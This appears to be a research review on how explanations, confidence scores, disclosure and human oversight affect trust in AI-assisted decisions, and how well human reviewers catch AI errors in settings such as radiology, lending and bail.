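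| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | AI errors corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by the language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The language model's explanations raised people's accuracy by 24 points compared with its answers alone. About 16 of those points came from accepting more right answers (0.6 × 26.7) and 8 from correcting more errors (0.4 × 20). People who read these explanations were also more accurate than the AI, which was right 60% of the time, so they were not just following it more often.

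The format of the task may explain the contrast. An LSAT question and its explanation are both text, so a reader can check whether each step follows from the passage. With a visual puzzle, the reader has to match a written description to a picture, which may be as hard as solving the puzzle. But the tasks also used different models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet explained the puzzles, while the newer ChatGPT-5 explained the LSAT questions and may have written better explanations. Each group had only 20 people. Even with the best explanations, participants left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

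### What experts looked for in an explanation

Some of the best evidence on how people with relevant knowledge use explanations comes from trivia tournaments. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) had 23 experienced players compete in teams with AI systems. On some questions, a team agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AI systems with confidence scores and explanations, and then chose a final answer. The researchers recorded 1,440 of these decisions.

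The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Someone who always picked the better of the two AI answers would have reached only 77.6%, so the teams contributed knowledge of their own. In a few cases they found the right answer when neither they nor the AI systems had it at first.

When an explanation cited specific clues from the question, teams abandoned wrong first answers 12% more often. In one case, one AI system agreed with the team and reported 95% confidence, while another gave a different answer with 80% confidence. A player said the second system's citation was more trustworthy because it came from the question itself. The team switched to the second system's answer, which was right.

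Players also responded to features that were weak guides to whether an answer was right. Gor and colleagues tested how well each of 57 features of the explanations, taken alone, predicted that the AI was right and that a team would choose its answer. Ratings of how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question and how coherent its reasoning was predicted correctness with 76% and 72% accuracy. The teams' choices were easier to predict from whether the explanation contained quotations (70%) and how closely its wording resembled the question (66%). Only grounding in evidence was among the six best predictors of both correctness and the teams' choices.

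Because this was not a randomised experiment, systems that cited clues may also have been better systems, or may have cited clues more on easier questions. The players' comments suggest that explanations were rarely decisive. When teams revised an answer, they mostly relied on agreement between the two AI systems (54.8% of decisions) or their own knowledge (35.0%), and relied on an explanation in only 4.4%. A designer could reasonably require explanations to cite evidence, but a citation helps only if the user reads it and can tell whether it supports the answer.

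### Making people think first

Another approach, called cognitive forcing, is to make people think before they see or accept an AI's output. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) describes three versions proposed in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021). A system can delay its output, let users choose whether to see it, or require them to commit to their own answer first. Buçinca and colleagues found that requiring a first answer reduced overreliance more than showing an explanation did, and also lowered people's reported trust.

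Asking users to work out their own answer before they see the AI's is appealing if people accept wrong outputs because checking is too much effort. A user who has done this has already done much of the checking and will notice when the AI disagrees.

Spillner and colleagues tested this and found the opposite. They asked 298 people to imagine working in a university's student support office and to predict whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI system predicted 11 of the 15 outcomes correctly. About half the participants saw its prediction immediately, and the rest had to give their own first. In each group, about half also saw an explanation that highlighted the three facts most in line with the prediction.

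Answering first multiplied the odds of accepting a wrong prediction by about 1.6, so someone who would otherwise have accepted it half the time would do so about 61% of the time. The explanations had no significant effect on overreliance. Participants who answered first also took longer, averaging 16.4 minutes compared with 13.8.

The researchers had reason to expect the reverse even from bored participants, because sticking to their first answers would have saved effort. They suggest that people who had spent time on a case were more open to the AI's advice. The result may also be partly due to the particular cases, because the AI made only four errors and everyone saw the same four. Participants had no stake in the outcome and never learned during the task whether they were right. The explanations came from simple rules rather than a working model, so they couldn't reveal a real system's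 weaknesses.

Reported trust was a poor indicator of overreliance. Answering first increased overreliance whether or not people saw explanations. Among people who saw explanations, those who answered first also trusted the AI more than those who didn't (3.34 compared with 3.09 out of 5), but among people who saw none, trust was about the same either way. Across all participants, trust had a correlation of only 0.25 with how often they agreed with the AI, so it accounted for about 6% of the variation in agreement.

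Earlier experiments don't settle the matter. Spillner and colleagues cite one in which veterinary radiologists who answered first agreed with an AI less often, and another in which answering first improved people's performance. They point out that performance could improve just because people agree more often with an AI that is more accurate than they are. Accuracy gains from explanations have the same problem. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions*, also cite several studies that warn of this. A hospital that wants its doctors to answer first should therefore test whether they then reject more of the AI's wrong outputs, not only whether their overall accuracy improves.

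### Adding an explanation to a confidence score

Tomsett and colleagues expected stated confidence and explanations to work best together, but experiments have found little sign of this in people's decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) tested the combination with people and an AI that were about equally accurate. People who saw the AI's predictions and confidence did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations brought no further improvement. Later researchers cite the study as a reason to worry that explanations encourage overreliance. Explanations can still help people understand a model and anticipate its predictions, which may matter to someone who works with the same system for months.

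Cau and Spano compared four kinds of explanation in a task much like the loan officer's. They asked 288 people, most with no lending experience, to accept or reject eight loan applications each. One group had no AI. Another saw the AI's prediction, its confidence and its accuracy in earlier tests. The other four groups saw all this plus one kind of explanation: similar past cases, feature weights, a rule that the prediction followed, or counterfactuals.

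When confidence was high, the odds that participants would follow the AI were about 3.4 times as great, which would raise a 50% acceptance rate to 77%. The explanations did not significantly change this effect. Feature weights, which the researchers had expected to work best, did not significantly improve accuracy, and the groups did not differ significantly in direct comparisons.

Participants also ranked what had mattered most to their decisions, and they put the applicant's details first. They ranked the AI's figures and its explanation about equally when its confidence was low, but ranked the figures higher when its confidence was high. They therefore gave the explanation the least weight when it could have exposed a confident mistake. Such mistakes were a real danger here, because the displayed accuracy was 83% but the AI was right on only five of the eight applications.

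Cau and Spano also report, from analyses they had not planned, that counterfactuals improved accuracy overall and made people follow right predictions more, but may have lowered accuracy when the AI was right. The last two findings are hard to reconcile, because when the only choices are to accept or reject a loan, anyone who follows a right prediction is right. Researchers should run a planned test of counterfactuals before any lender adopts them on this evidence. Participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than feature weights, so a developer who only asked users which explanation was clearest could reject the more useful one.

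Showing people more information doesn't necessarily help them judge each output on its merits either. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the United Kingdom an AI system's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Each assessment came with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the areas that had influenced the result. The reliability score indicated whether the image resembled the system's training data, much like the warning in Tomsett and colleagues' example of the military analyst.

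All participants saw the same display, but the researchers varied the introduction. Some participants saw examples of confident predictions, uncertain ones or both. Another group saw both and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening an image of the same lesion could change the prediction a great deal. Because the display didn't vary, the experiment can't show whether it was better than a simpler one.

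Only this warning about limitations made people's ratings of individual cases differ from those of people who had seen no examples. The difference appeared on only some measures of how well trust matched performance. Participants' ratings of trust and their estimates of accuracy had a correlation of at least 0.87, so they may not have seen these as separate questions.

Participants' trust did not match the system's performance any more closely as they worked through the 15 cases, but they never found out which lesions were cancerous, so they had little to learn from. The trivia teams could see their AI systems succeed and fail, and they got better at picking the right answer when the two systems disagreed, with their success rate rising from 27.1% to 75.0% over the rounds.

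## Do reasons and human involvement win the trust of the people a decision affects?

Reasons specific to a person's own case make a decision seem considerably fairer, and even an uninformative reason helps a little. People also prefer a procedure that involves a human, but in the most detailed comparison they cared more about accuracy, cost and the right to appeal. Nearly all of this evidence comes from surveys, so it shows how people respond to a written description of a procedure.

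### What an affected person can judge

Unlike a loan officer, a loan applicant usually can't check or overrule an AI system's score. She doesn't know how the bank treated other people, and she will never learn whether a refusal was right. *Ruled by robots* (2024) points out that organisations can decide whether to delegate a decision to an algorithm and how much weight to give its suggestions, while the people affected have no direct influence.

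She can still judge how the bank went about it. Psychologists distinguish the fairness of an outcome from procedural fairness, the fairness of the steps that led to it. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, write that people look at how an authority reaches its decisions, for example whether it is neutral and tries to be accurate, and at whether it treats people with respect. Earlier research links both to whether people see an authority as legitimate and obey it. An algorithm could help or hurt on either count, since it may seem free of personal bias but may also make someone feel like a data point.

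Researchers who study affected people often measure perceived fairness, which isn't the same as trust. They usually run survey experiments, in which they describe a decision, vary a detail at random, and compare the ratings of people who read different versions.

In a conjoint experiment, respondents see two systems side by side, each with a random mix of features, and choose the one they prefer. This forces them to make trade-offs. A respondent may have to choose between a system with more human input and one that makes fewer mistakes, whereas almost anyone would accept a human check that had no downside.

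Researchers summarise the choices with the average marginal component effect (AMCE). For a feature that changes from a reference level $a_0$ to another level $a$,

$$\text{AMCE}(a)=\sum_b P(b)\,\bigl[\Pr(\text{chosen}\mid a,b)-\Pr(\text{chosen}\mid a_0,b)\bigr]$$

where $b$ stands for everything else on the screen and $P(b)$ is how often that combination appears. If respondents choose systems that allow appeals 55% of the time and systems that don't 45% of the time, removing appeals has an effect of −10 percentage points.

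### What a reason adds, even an empty one

In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) tested how giving reasons for a decision affects its perceived fairness. They surveyed 4,250 people in Germany, with quotas to match the population by age, gender and education. Each participant read about three decisions by public authorities. An asylum seeker wanted to move to a reception centre near his sister, a mother wanted a bilingual daycare place for her daughter, and a graduate wanted to enter a master's programme in psychology. Participants saw either a signature showing that a human had made the decision or a statement that the process was fully automated. They rated the fairness of the outcome and of the applicant's treatment from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the two ratings.

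The letters gave one of four kinds of reason or none. The table shows how many points each kind added over no reason, and how much higher human decisions still scored than automated ones.

| Reason | In the daycare letter | Gain for human decisions | Gain for automated decisions | Lead of human decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The refusal only | – | – | Above 0.47 |
| Empty | The allocation follows the applicable regulations | 0.39 | 0.30 | Above 0.47 |
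| General rule | Places depend on the capacity of the chosen centres | 0.34 | 0.48 | Above 0.47 |
| Counterfactual | The rule, and that considering centres further away could have led to an offer | 0.74 | 1.10 | 0.21 |
| Causal | The rule, and that the chosen centres have no free places | 0.82 | 1.22 | 0.17 |

Reasons tailored to the case raised ratings most, and they helped automated decisions more than human ones. With these reasons, the gap between human and automated decisions was no longer statistically significant for the asylum seeker or the graduate. It remained significant for the daycare place, where human decisions were still rated 0.26 points higher with a causal reason and 0.36 points higher with a counterfactual one.

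Averaged over all the letters in the experiment, a human decision scored 0.42 points higher than an automated one, while a causal reason added 1.02 points. Participants rated an automated decision with a causal reason about 0.64 points fairer than a human decision with no reason. An agency that can make only one improvement would apparently gain more goodwill by explaining each decision than by having an official sign it.

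The gain from the empty reason is less welcome, because every public authority is supposed to follow the applicable regulations, so the sentence gives the mother no information about her case. It still produced roughly half the gain of a causal reason when a human decided, and a quarter when the decision was automated. In the university case, participants rated human decisions with the empty reason no less fair than those with a tailored one. They also preferred the empty reason to the general rule, which was much longer there than in the other cases. Henning and Langenbach suggest that the rule's length may have put people off, although their design can't confirm this.

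The mother can check a tailored reason by phoning the daycare centres and asking whether they are full. But the decisions in the study were invented, so participants could not tell a true reason from a false one, and a plausible false reason would presumably have raised the ratings just as much. The cases were also simple. A full daycare centre is a clear cause of a refusal, whereas a credit model may weigh hundreds of inputs. Henning and Langenbach leave open whether their results hold for more complex or disputed decisions.

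They also note that several different changes might each have altered the result, so someone has to choose which counterfactual to mention. A truthful one could reveal that the decision depended on something the law forbids, so an agency that mainly wants to look fair has a motive to pick a harmless one.

Giving reasons does not always win trust. The University of Tokyo's *Explainable AI for Government* summarises two experiments by Naomi Aoki and colleagues (2024) with senior officers of Japanese companies. In one, participants imagined that a ministry's algorithm had rejected their company's grant application; in the other, they imagined that a tax authority's algorithm had selected their company for an inspection. Some were told they would get no explanation. Others read a general description of the kind of explanation available: feature weights, similar past cases, a counterfactual, or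 a comparison of outcomes between groups.

Some kinds of explanation improved participants' views of the decision's fairness, accuracy and trustworthiness, but none made the tax inspection seem fairer. The detailed results also differed between the two experiments. Participants never saw an explanation, so the experiments measured the effect of being offered one. That may be why the results were less consistent than in Germany, where people read the reasons, but the decisions and participants also differed.

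### How much human involvement counts

Studies that compare full automation with some human involvement mostly find that people prefer human involvement. Aoki, of the University of Tokyo, published an earlier online experiment on nursing care plans, and its title stresses the importance for public trust of assuring people that "humans are still in the decision loop". Orbán and Stefkovics (2025), in *Trust in artificial intelligence*, surveyed 2,100 people in Hungary, who trusted decisions about medical diagnoses, hiring and transport more when humans were involved, but not decisions about financial investments.

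Hermstrüwer and Langenbach had participants read about predictive policing, school admissions and the placement of refugees, and varied how involved a human was in the decision. In one version an official decided alone, and in another an algorithm made a decision that no human could override. In the other two, an official used an algorithm and either analysed every case before deciding or usually relied on the algorithm and analysed only some cases.

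Participants thought the procedure was fairest when an algorithm made a prediction and an official always analysed the case too, and least fair when it was fully automated. Their beliefs about which procedure was more accurate partly explained the difference. They did not seem to care much whether a human did all the work or a machine did most of it. This is worrying because an official who usually follows the algorithm will miss many of its mistakes.

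People don't always prefer a human to a machine. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite a study in which students considered a university's admissions algorithm fairer than a human committee. In another, Black participants preferred red-light cameras to police officers when a picture suggested that the local force had too few Black officers. Gaozhao, Wright and Gainey also report in *Bureaucrat or Artificial Intelligence* that people's preferences depend on who the official is. Someone who expects prejudice from officials may have good reason to see human involvement as a risk.

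Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, compared human involvement with other features of AI systems. In December 2019 they ran a conjoint experiment in a survey of 2,143 people in the United Kingdom. Respondents chose between systems for processing work visas, then between systems for issuing residents' parking permits. For half the respondents, parking permits depended on where the applicant lived, and officials had little discretion. For the rest, permits depended on need and caring responsibilities, and officials had a lot of discretion.

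The table shows how much each change raised or lowered the chance that respondents would choose a system, in percentage points.

| Change to the system | Visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human share of the decision rises from none to 25% | +1 | +1 | +4 |
| Human share rises from none to 75% | +4 | +3 | +1 |
| Algorithm's accuracy rises from 80% to 90% | +8 | +7 | +4 |
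| Algorithm's accuracy rises from 80% to 99% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Cost per application rises from £10 to £100 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| Applicants lose the right to appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| Information about the algorithm is unavailable | −3 | −5 | −3 |

For visas, these effects imply that respondents chose systems with no human share about 48% of the time and those with a 75% share about 52% of the time. They chose the least accurate systems about 41% of the time and the most accurate about 59%. The size of an effect depends on the range researchers choose, and the error rates here ran from 20% down to 1%. But even halving the error rate, from 20% to 10%, mattered about twice as much as a 75% human share. Raising the cost of a visa application to £1,000 lowered support by 20 points.

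When officials had a lot of discretion over parking permits, support peaked at a human share of 25%. Horvath and colleagues read this as a wish to limit human input. This is surprising because judging someone's need or caring responsibilities seems like a task for a person. Respondents may have worried about favouritism, but the researchers did not ask them why. The evidence is also weak, because the four-point gain at 25% was significant only at the 10% level, and the one-point gains at 50% and 75% could easily be due to chance. The three-point gain in the other parking task was no more reliable, so only the visa result is solid evidence that respondents wanted more human input.

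The researchers had expected human involvement to make people more tolerant of a system's other faults, such as low accuracy or the lack of an appeal. They tested 66 combinations of human involvement and another fault across the three tasks. Only one was significant at the 5% level, although chance alone would produce about three. In that case, a 75% human share reduced the penalty for a £100 parking permit by seven points. Respondents may have accepted that an official's time costs money, but one result out of 66 is weak evidence for that.

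Two details of the design may have made the effect of human involvement look small. Respondents were told that an administrator processed the application even when the algorithm made 100% of the decision, so they never compared human involvement with a procedure that involved no human. It is also hard to picture an official making 25% of a decision. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach described whether the official analyses each case, which is easier to understand.

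Accuracy information may also help explain why human involvement matters less in conjoint experiments. When a survey says nothing about accuracy, people may take a human's presence as a sign that the decision is more likely to be right. Horvath and colleagues told respondents how accurate the algorithm was, so respondents had less reason to rely on that sign. *Public Attitudes on Performance for Algorithmic and Human Decision-Makers* fits this explanation. When humans and algorithms performed equally well, respondents still tended to favour humans, but the preference came from a subset who expected humans to do better in the real world. Another group expected algorithms to do better and preferred them.

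People differed in how much they wanted a human involved. Horvath and colleagues asked respondents whether they would rather use a smartphone app or deal with an official when, for example, applying for a permit. Among those who preferred an official, support for a visa system rose from 47% with no human involvement to 54% with 75% human involvement. Those who preferred an app were largely indifferent to the level of involvement.

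Haim and Yogev (2025), in *What Do People Want From Algorithms?*, found more support for human involvement in the United States. They asked 1,213 adults to judge five proposals for using an algorithm in a government programme, with nine features varied at random. Respondents found the proposals more acceptable if people would receive notice, an explanation and a chance to be heard, and if a human took part in the decision. Accuracy mattered most to judgements of efficiency, while policy area mattered most to judgements of fairness and acceptability. Adding a human reviewer may therefore not make a proposal acceptable to people who dislike its purpose.

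Scholars may worry about some features of algorithms more than the public does. *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement* reports two conjoint studies in Germany, with more than 3,000 participants in total, on algorithms for policing and healthcare. Participants were willing to give up transparency and a say in the design for small gains in effectiveness. Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward (2018), in *Trust in Public Policy Algorithms*, also found that several common concerns among scholars mattered little to the public. The concerns could still be valid, since people who choose between imaginary systems may value transparency more if they later receive a wrong decision that nobody will explain.

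Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, found that trust can rise even as people feel less in control. In their British survey experiment on taxes, welfare benefits and bail, descriptions that stressed AI's efficiency raised trust in government but lowered people's sense of control. Descriptions that stressed that people could not understand the AI's decisions, challenge them or easily return to the old system sharply lowered both. An agency that measured only trust after introducing an efficient system could miss the loss of control until a dispute revealed it.

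### What people lose by admitting that they used AI

An organisation that says a human oversees its AI also discloses that it uses AI, and this disclosure alone can reduce trust. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann (2025) ran 13 experiments on this with more than 5,000 participants. Ober (2025) reports in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* that students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. The effect appeared even among people who knew AI well and used it often.

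Schilke and Reimann also tried gentler wording, such as saying that AI had only done the proofreading or that a human had reviewed its output. Every version still lowered trust compared with saying nothing about AI, although mentioning human review might make the drop smaller.

This result and the finding that people like a human in the process can both hold, because the comparisons differ. Horvath and colleagues' respondents knew that every system used AI, and many preferred more human input. In the disclosure experiments, the alternative was someone who did not mention AI, and people probably assumed that this person had worked without it. Human review can make AI output seem better without making it seem as good as human work.

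In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann investigated why trust falls. They first asked 130 people to imagine an acquaintance in human resources who says she uses ChatGPT to screen job applicants, and 76 of them questioned whether this was socially appropriate. Some called it unusual or insincere, and some thought she was avoiding her own work. One objected that she was "outsourcing her job to an unreliable piece of technology".

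In a follow-up experiment, 94 people imagined working in a warehouse and read a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. When they learned that the director had drafted the letter with ChatGPT, their average trust in him was 2.38, compared with 2.81 when AI was not mentioned. They also considered his way of working less typical and the director less committed and authentic. Schilke and Reimann think that the departure from normal practice comes first and leads people to doubt a person's commitment and sincerity. But they measured these beliefs without manipulating them, so the experiment does not establish that order.

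If this account is right, the loss of trust has more to do with unwritten rules about human effort than with the quality of the work, so it may shrink as AI use becomes normal. It may also be partly unwarranted, because the letter was the same either way. But someone who expects a manager to think hard before dismissing an employee might reasonably take the use of ChatGPT as a sign that he didn't.

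The Darden School of Business' *AI disclosure dilemma* reports two experiments with more than 4,000 participants. Labelling a news story "AI-generated" lowered trust in it by 7 to 14 percentage points, whether the story was true or false. The label therefore did not help readers tell true stories from false ones.

More detail doesn't necessarily solve this. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compared news stories with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. About two-thirds of the 40 participants preferred detailed disclosures, and most of those who preferred one line wanted the option to see more. But the study still found a trade-off between readers' wish for transparency and their trust in news written with AI.

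Keeping quiet about AI use is risky for organisations, because Schilke and Reimann found that trust falls furthest when a third party reveals it. *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (University of Arizona, 2025), their article for a general audience, concludes that being open may be the better policy. A legal duty to disclose would not remove the loss of trust. According to the journal's summary of the 13 experiments (OBHDP, 2025), trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory.

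### The effect of a claim about oversight

In all these experiments, participants only read about oversight. Horvath and colleagues' respondents saw a line in a table, and Henning and Langenbach's saw a signature. No official reviewed anything, so the results measure the effect of claiming that a human is involved, which would have been the same if the claim were false.

In *Ties of Trust*, Paraschou, Karamanidis and colleagues (2025) showed 29 people two charts of how polarised politicians' speeches were. They told everyone that ChatGPT had produced both charts, and told about half that a human had also validated the second. They report that human involvement of this kind increased trust. The sample was small and the participants were users of the tool rather than people affected by a decision, but the groups differed only in what the researchers told them about the charts.

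A true statement about oversight can also mislead. Suppose two benefits offices each make 100 decisions with the same AI system, which gets 20 wrong in each office. Staff correct 15 of the errors in the first office and one in the second. Both offices can truthfully write "a member of staff reviewed this decision" on every letter. Claimants who see only that sentence have no reason to trust one office more than the other, although the first leaves 5 wrong decisions in place and the second leaves 19.

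None of these experiments varied how well the overseers work, as Jacovi and colleagues' test of warranted trust would require for oversight. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach came closest, because two of their descriptions differed in how thoroughly the official examined the cases, and participants thought the thorough version fairer. This suggests that people would make good use of accurate information about a review if they had it. Testing whether real overseers catch errors requires different experiments, with reviewers as the participants.

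Affected people can learn more from an appeal than from a statement that someone has already checked the decision. A claimant who appeals can submit evidence, see whether the reply addresses it, and tell others if it doesn't. In Horvath and colleagues' experiment, removing the right to appeal lowered support for a visa system by nine points, while removing a 75% human share lowered it by four.

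## Does the human overseer catch the system's errors?

Human overseers miss many of an AI system's errors and overturn some of its correct outputs. Some overseers still improve the results, usually because they have more to work with than the AI's output, such as their own knowledge of a case or the freedom to look for other options. A promise of human review may reassure the public, but the value of the review depends on what the reviewer can see and do, and on how much time they have.

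### Three forms of oversight

A person can approve each decision before it takes effect, watch the system at work and step in when something looks wrong, or review its results in aggregate afterwards. OpenAI combined all three in Operator, an agent that uses a computer on a person's behalf. Zhang, Guo and Li (2024) write in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* that users had to confirm significant actions and could follow the agent in a "watch mode", and that a detection system helped people audit the agent's behaviour later.

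Approval can stop a bad decision before it does harm, but it takes time in every case. Monitoring takes less time per decision, but the monitor has to notice the problem soon enough to act. Aggregate review comes too late for the first people harmed, but it can reveal patterns that are not visible in any single case. In the test with invented loan applications, for example, an officer who saw one application at a time would have had little chance of noticing that a model slightly favoured minority religions, whereas an auditor with thousands of decisions could have found it. Most experiments on overseers concern approval, with a person accepting or rejecting outputs one by one.

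### Four conditions, and two minutes per file

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues start from the idea that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold. Suppose a caseworker in a benefits office has two minutes per file to review an AI system's recommendations.

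| Condition | What the overseer needs | The caseworker's position |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The ability to change the system or its effects | She can override a refusal, but each override requires a ten-minute report |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the situation to see the risk and what would reduce it | She can read the summary but not the payslips and letters behind it |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive | She reviews 240 files in an eight-hour day, and most need no change |
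| Fitting intentions | The will to reduce the risk | She wants to be fair, but her manager judges her by the number of files she clears |

The overseer has real power to override the AI. Sterz and colleagues distinguish an option that is merely unattractive from a "pseudo-option", such as a stop button that doesn't work. Her main problem is epistemic access, or knowing enough to tell when the AI is wrong. If the AI is wrong in 5% of files, she will receive 12 files with errors a day, and many of those errors may be visible only in documents she has no time to open.

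She could instead check fewer files properly. At 20 minutes each, she could check 24 a day, and if she picked them at random, they would contain 1.2 of the 12 errors on average. Sterz and colleagues suggest that software could preselect the outputs a person reviews. If it selected the 24 files with the lowest stated confidence, and half the errors were in those files, she would examine six errors. If the AI stated high confidence in most of its errors, she would examine few of them and have no reason to suspect the files containing the rest.

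A manager can use the four conditions to see what to fix, but not to tell how much is enough. Sterz and colleagues leave terms such as "sufficient" knowledge vague on purpose, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different kinds of oversight.

Catching errors is also only half of the task, because a reviewer can spoil decisions that were right. Let $e$ be the share of outputs that are wrong, $d$ the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and $f$ the share of right outputs that she changes to wrong ones. Review reduces the number of errors only if

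$$e \times d > (1-e) \times f$$

If the caseworker corrects six of the system's 12 errors, the office is better off only if she overturns fewer than six (2.6%) of the 228 right decisions. The more accurate the system is, the less room she has for such mistakes.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and seven called for human input to be "meaningful". They all assume that people can oversee the algorithms, and Green argues that nearly all the evidence contradicts this.

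One reason is that an agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to spot its bad predictions. This is an old problem in automation. Green thinks judging a prediction is harder than making one. But as with confidence scores, a less accurate person can still help if she knows something the system doesn't. We need experiments to find out how often this happens.

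Green's second claim is that oversight rules do harm when the overseers can't do the job. If officials and the public believe a person will catch the errors, they may accept an algorithm they would otherwise reject. His main example is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS at sentencing. COMPAS is a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court was worried about errors and bias, and relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that the score is useless unless it changes some sentences, and if it does, it has to be good enough for that.

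He doesn't want to leave decisions to the algorithm either. He proposes that an agency first justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and give evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan before anyone used the system. The main check would come when the agency decides whether to buy the software, rather than when a caseworker uses it.

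### What reviewers do with wrong outputs

Green relies partly on his own experiments with Yiling Chen on risk scores. Algorithmic advice could make people's predictions more accurate, but they were usually wrong when they departed from it, and they showed racial bias in how they used it. In simulated decisions about whether to release defendants before trial, seeing a score also led people, without realising it, to give risk more weight relative to other considerations. A reviewer affected this way may be unable to supply the wider judgement that the rules expect, even if the score is accurate.

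Automation bias can be severe even among trained professionals. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked radiologists to rate mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, a standard measure of how suspicious a breast image looks. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists each read 50 images with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

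| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Implied score on the 40 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 71% |

Accepting every suggestion would have scored 70%. Based on the approximate implied scores, only the very experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years in practice according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), appears to have done better, and only slightly. The less experienced groups missed most of the errors and departed from about a fifth of the correct suggestions.

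The study compares wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with no suggestions, so part of the gap may exist because right suggestions helped. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the AI was simulated and that the figures can't be applied directly to a clinic. Still, the result shows that a qualified reader with the image in front of her can miss an error, because the wrong suggestion affects how she reads the image.

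*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* includes the missing comparison. Nine readers each assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI falsely marked a suspected aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel). Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only seven with the false alarms. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. With so few readers, the exact figures are uncertain, but both studies suggest that expertise at least partly protects against automation bias.

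Reviewers can make the same mistake in real-world use. Green cites a study of live facial recognition in London in which police judged the computer's matches correct about three times as often as the matches were.

### When the overseer can see the problem and goes along with it

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on whether professionals would stop an AI system from discriminating. The researchers recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals earned more if an applicant they chose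 had done well on the sums or repaid generously.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest received them from a "generic" AI that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had and warned that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how many pluses or minuses an applicant received for being male or female.

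Participants followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. Those who decided alone somewhat favoured women. Those who used the fair AI showed no gender preference, while the discriminatory AI led participants to favour men and to discriminate against Italians.

However, even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice. Participants' own preferences affected their choices just as much with AI as without it, and some overrode the fair AI in favour of the kind of applicant they liked. The AI's influence was weak, but apparently enough to reverse a small gender preference.

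These professionals had the power to override the system and could see the discrimination on the screen, but they lacked what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions. The experiment paid them to pick good performers, not to prevent discrimination, and in follow-up interviews participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. Sterz and colleagues warn of this conflict when one person both makes hiring decisions and checks them for unfairness. The result might have been different if a separate reviewer had been responsible only for fairness, but the experiment is strong evidence against relying on the ordinary decision-maker to correct a biased system.

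### Judges who often disagree with the score

The best field evidence comes from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges decide whether to release an arrested person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to demand cash bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 cases. In about half of them, chosen at random, the judge saw a recommendation along with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a score based on age and nine facts about criminal history.

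Judges' decisions matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when they didn't see it and in 75.5% when they did. Judges who saw it still disagreed with it in about a quarter of cases.

| Recommendation the judge saw | Judge chose a signature bond | Judge demanded cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 543 | 70 |
| Cash bail | 162 | 173 |

Judges rejected almost half of the recommendations for cash bail (162 of 335), but only about one in nine of those for a signature bond.

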